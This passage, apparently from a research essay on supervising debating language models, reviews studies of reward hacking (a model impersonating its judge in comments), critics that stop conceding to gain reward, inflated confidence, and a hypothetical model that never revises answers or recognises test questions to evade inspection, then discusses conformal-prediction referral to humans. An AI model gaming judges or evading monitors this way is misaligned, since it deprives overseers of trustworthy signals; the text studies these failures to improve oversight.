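The closest evidence is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge that set its rewards. The model soon learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated it. Adding a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution, largely prevented this. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level instead of declining. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the rewards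 came from an answer key.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By late in training it rarely did, because conceding lowered its reward. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, and before the researchers limited the length of its critiques, it won almost every time by writing at length. A critic that concedes is not revising its own answer, but the experiment shows that rewards can train a model to concede less often, which is a warning for anyone who wants to use revisions to oversee AI systems.

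Putting models in competition can make them more confident even without training. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), debaters' average confidence in winning rose from 73% to 83% during a debate. Models that knew they were debating a copy of themselves, with a 50% chance of winning, still ended at 57%. *The Confidence Game* (2026) reports that a language model that stood to gain when a user delegated work to it severely inflated its confidence in nearly every situation.

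Firmness may benefit an agent even if no supervisor is watching for it. According to *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), an agent's influence on its group tracks its stubbornness closely and its competence less closely. Firmness may also be easy to produce. For *Nudgeability* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence expressing confidence or doubt into models' reasoning. The choice of sentence typically changed a model's rate of delegating problems by about 21 percentage points, with little relation to whether the model could have solved the problem alone.

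None of these experiments rewarded a model for revising less after seeing its peers' answers, so they did not directly test this form of strategic firmness. The damage it would do depends on whether the supervisor notices. Suppose Kimi K2 learned never to change an answer. A supervisor who still relied on how often it used to revise right and wrong answers would raise the estimated chance that it was right from 65% to 72% every time it held firm, though the true chance would still be 65%. If the supervisor measured those two rates again, both would be zero, and the supervisor would ignore the model's firmness.

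One remedy is to keep measuring, by mixing in questions with known answers and showing the model peers' answers that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Developers should also avoid using revision records to set rewards in training. Neither step is certain to work. A model that recognises the test questions could revise towards its peers' answers only on those questions, and a model may benefit from appearing reliable in ways its developer never intended to reward.

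### Deciding when to ask a person

A supervisor does not have to settle every question. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, let a debating group act on some answers and refer the others to a person, using conformal prediction, a method that limits how often the right answer is left out by learning from labelled examples. It works in four steps:

1. Three different models answer, then revise over three more rounds. Each time, they give a probability for every answer option.
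2. The software averages the three models' probabilities.
3. On a set of questions with known answers, it finds a cutoff that about 95% of the right answers reach.
4. On a new question, it keeps every option that reaches the cutoff. If one option is left, the system acts on it. If several are left, a person chooses among them, and if none is left, a person reviews the whole question.

In the final round, the cutoff was 26% for mathematics, 2.7% for physics and 0.3% for law. If the average probabilities for three options were 90%, 6% and 4%, the system would act in mathematics, but in physics it would refer all three options to a person.

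In any round chosen in advance, the options kept are guaranteed to include the right answer at least 95% of the time on average. This holds even if the models' stated probabilities are poor, but it does not mean that 95% of the answers the system acts on are right. The guarantee also does not cover the practical version in the next table, which acts as soon as one option is left. The table compares that version with acting as soon as all three models agree, and its error rates are for questions settled before the final round.

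| Subject | Errors when acting on agreement | Errors when acting on a single remaining option | Referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.1% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Physics | 9.1% | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| Chemistry | 10.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Economics | 12.1% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| Psychology | 16.3% | 5.3% | 45.9% |
| Engineering | 17.4% | 4.5% | 47.4% |
| Health | 15.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |
| Law | 32.1% | 10.0% | 93.8% |

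The system makes fewer errors because it stops acting on doubtful questions, not because it reasons better. In law, it hands back nearly every question. Stricter settings can rule out too few answers to be useful. When Wang and colleagues aimed to include the right answer 99% of the time, the software often kept nearly all ten options. Further debate tended to make this worse because it made the models more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

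The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the labelled ones. In about a tenth of the labelled law questions, the right answer had an average probability below 1.6%. Anyone who applied the mathematics cutoff of 26% to law would therefore discard the right answer at least twice as often as intended. Revision rates have the same problem on harder questions.

Wang and colleagues report counts that allow a rough comparison, although they did not use revisions as a signal. By the final round, the three models all agreed on 4,020 questions and were wrong on 586 of them. They had initially disagreed on 469 of those 586, so at least one model must have changed its answer on each.

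| Reason for referring an agreed answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers referred |
|---|---|---|
| The models disagreed at first, so at least one changed its answer | 80% | 39–44% |
| Conformal prediction did not leave a single option | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Highest average probability was below 95% | 79.4% | 26.8% |

Changes of answer catch about as many mistakes as the other two signals but send a person more right answers to check. A supervisor could get the same warning without a second round by noticing that the first answers differed. To justify a second round, revision size has to add information beyond initial disagreement and stated confidence, perhaps through how far each model's probabilities moved. Conformal prediction is a fair way to test this because its guarantee holds for any score. A developer could include revision size in the score and see whether the system refers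 fewer questions to a person while still keeping the right answer 95% of the time.

Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, use the spread of positions for a different decision, which is when to stop a debate. They measure the spread as

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of agents that choose each option. H is zero when everyone agrees. The debate stops when H falls below

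maximum H × (1 − e^(−0.14n))

where n is the number of agents. With four options, the maximum is 2. Three agents have to get below 0.69, so a two-to-one split, at 0.92, keeps the debate going. Seven agents have to get below 1.25, so a four-to-three split, at 0.99, ends it.

On ten-option questions with seven agents, this rule scored 0.4 to 1.8 points higher than stopping at the first majority for the small models and a mixed group, and it used 21% to 34% fewer tokens. With only 100 questions, the accuracy gains could be chance. A supervisor could use the same measure to refer debates that stay divided, but would miss all 586 unanimous mistakes in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because their final spread was zero.

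Bilgin and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini score each agent's argument on eight criteria, such as evidence and logic. When the agents were three copies of the small model Phi-4, using these scores raised accuracy on a broad knowledge test to 67.2%, from 62.0% with the best rule that used no judge. But GPT-5 mini answered 90.8% of that test correctly by itself, so the result does not show that a weak judge can supervise strong debaters. When the debaters were also copies of GPT-5 mini, the judge made little difference.

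### Weighting answers or choosing what to inspect

A supervisor can use revision size to weight the systems' answers or to choose which cases a person should inspect. Weighting requires a much more reliable signal, because it depends on accurate rates for every system on the kind of question being asked, and a mistake in the weights can turn a correct group answer into a wrong one. Weighting by stated confidence requires similar care. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that weighting 16 answers from one small model by its confidence beat a plain majority vote, but advises testing such weights in the intended setting first.

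Using revision size to choose cases for a person to review only requires that a system's changed answers be wrong more often than the answers it keeps. The supervisor can compare each system's revisions with its usual ones, and a false alarm wastes a person's time but doesn't cause a wrong decision. In the earlier example of a model with 900 right answers out of 1,000, mistakes were about three times as common among changed answers as among all answers, whereas weighting votes by revision size barely improved the results.

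Carro and colleagues found a similar difference for confidence among human judges. After a debate, weighting votes by confidence raised group accuracy to 65.3%, from 62.5% with a plain vote. Keeping only individual judgements with confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%, but left the other cases undecided.

A system can avoid inspection by not changing its answers. Even a system that isn't trying to avoid inspection may keep most of its mistakes, as the model in that example did. The inspector should therefore spend some time on a random sample of unchanged answers, which would also keep the estimated rates up to date. The inspector must also be able to judge the cases. If a non-expert is right only 58% of the time even after reading a debate, a referred case may have to go to a specialist, or the system may have to wait.
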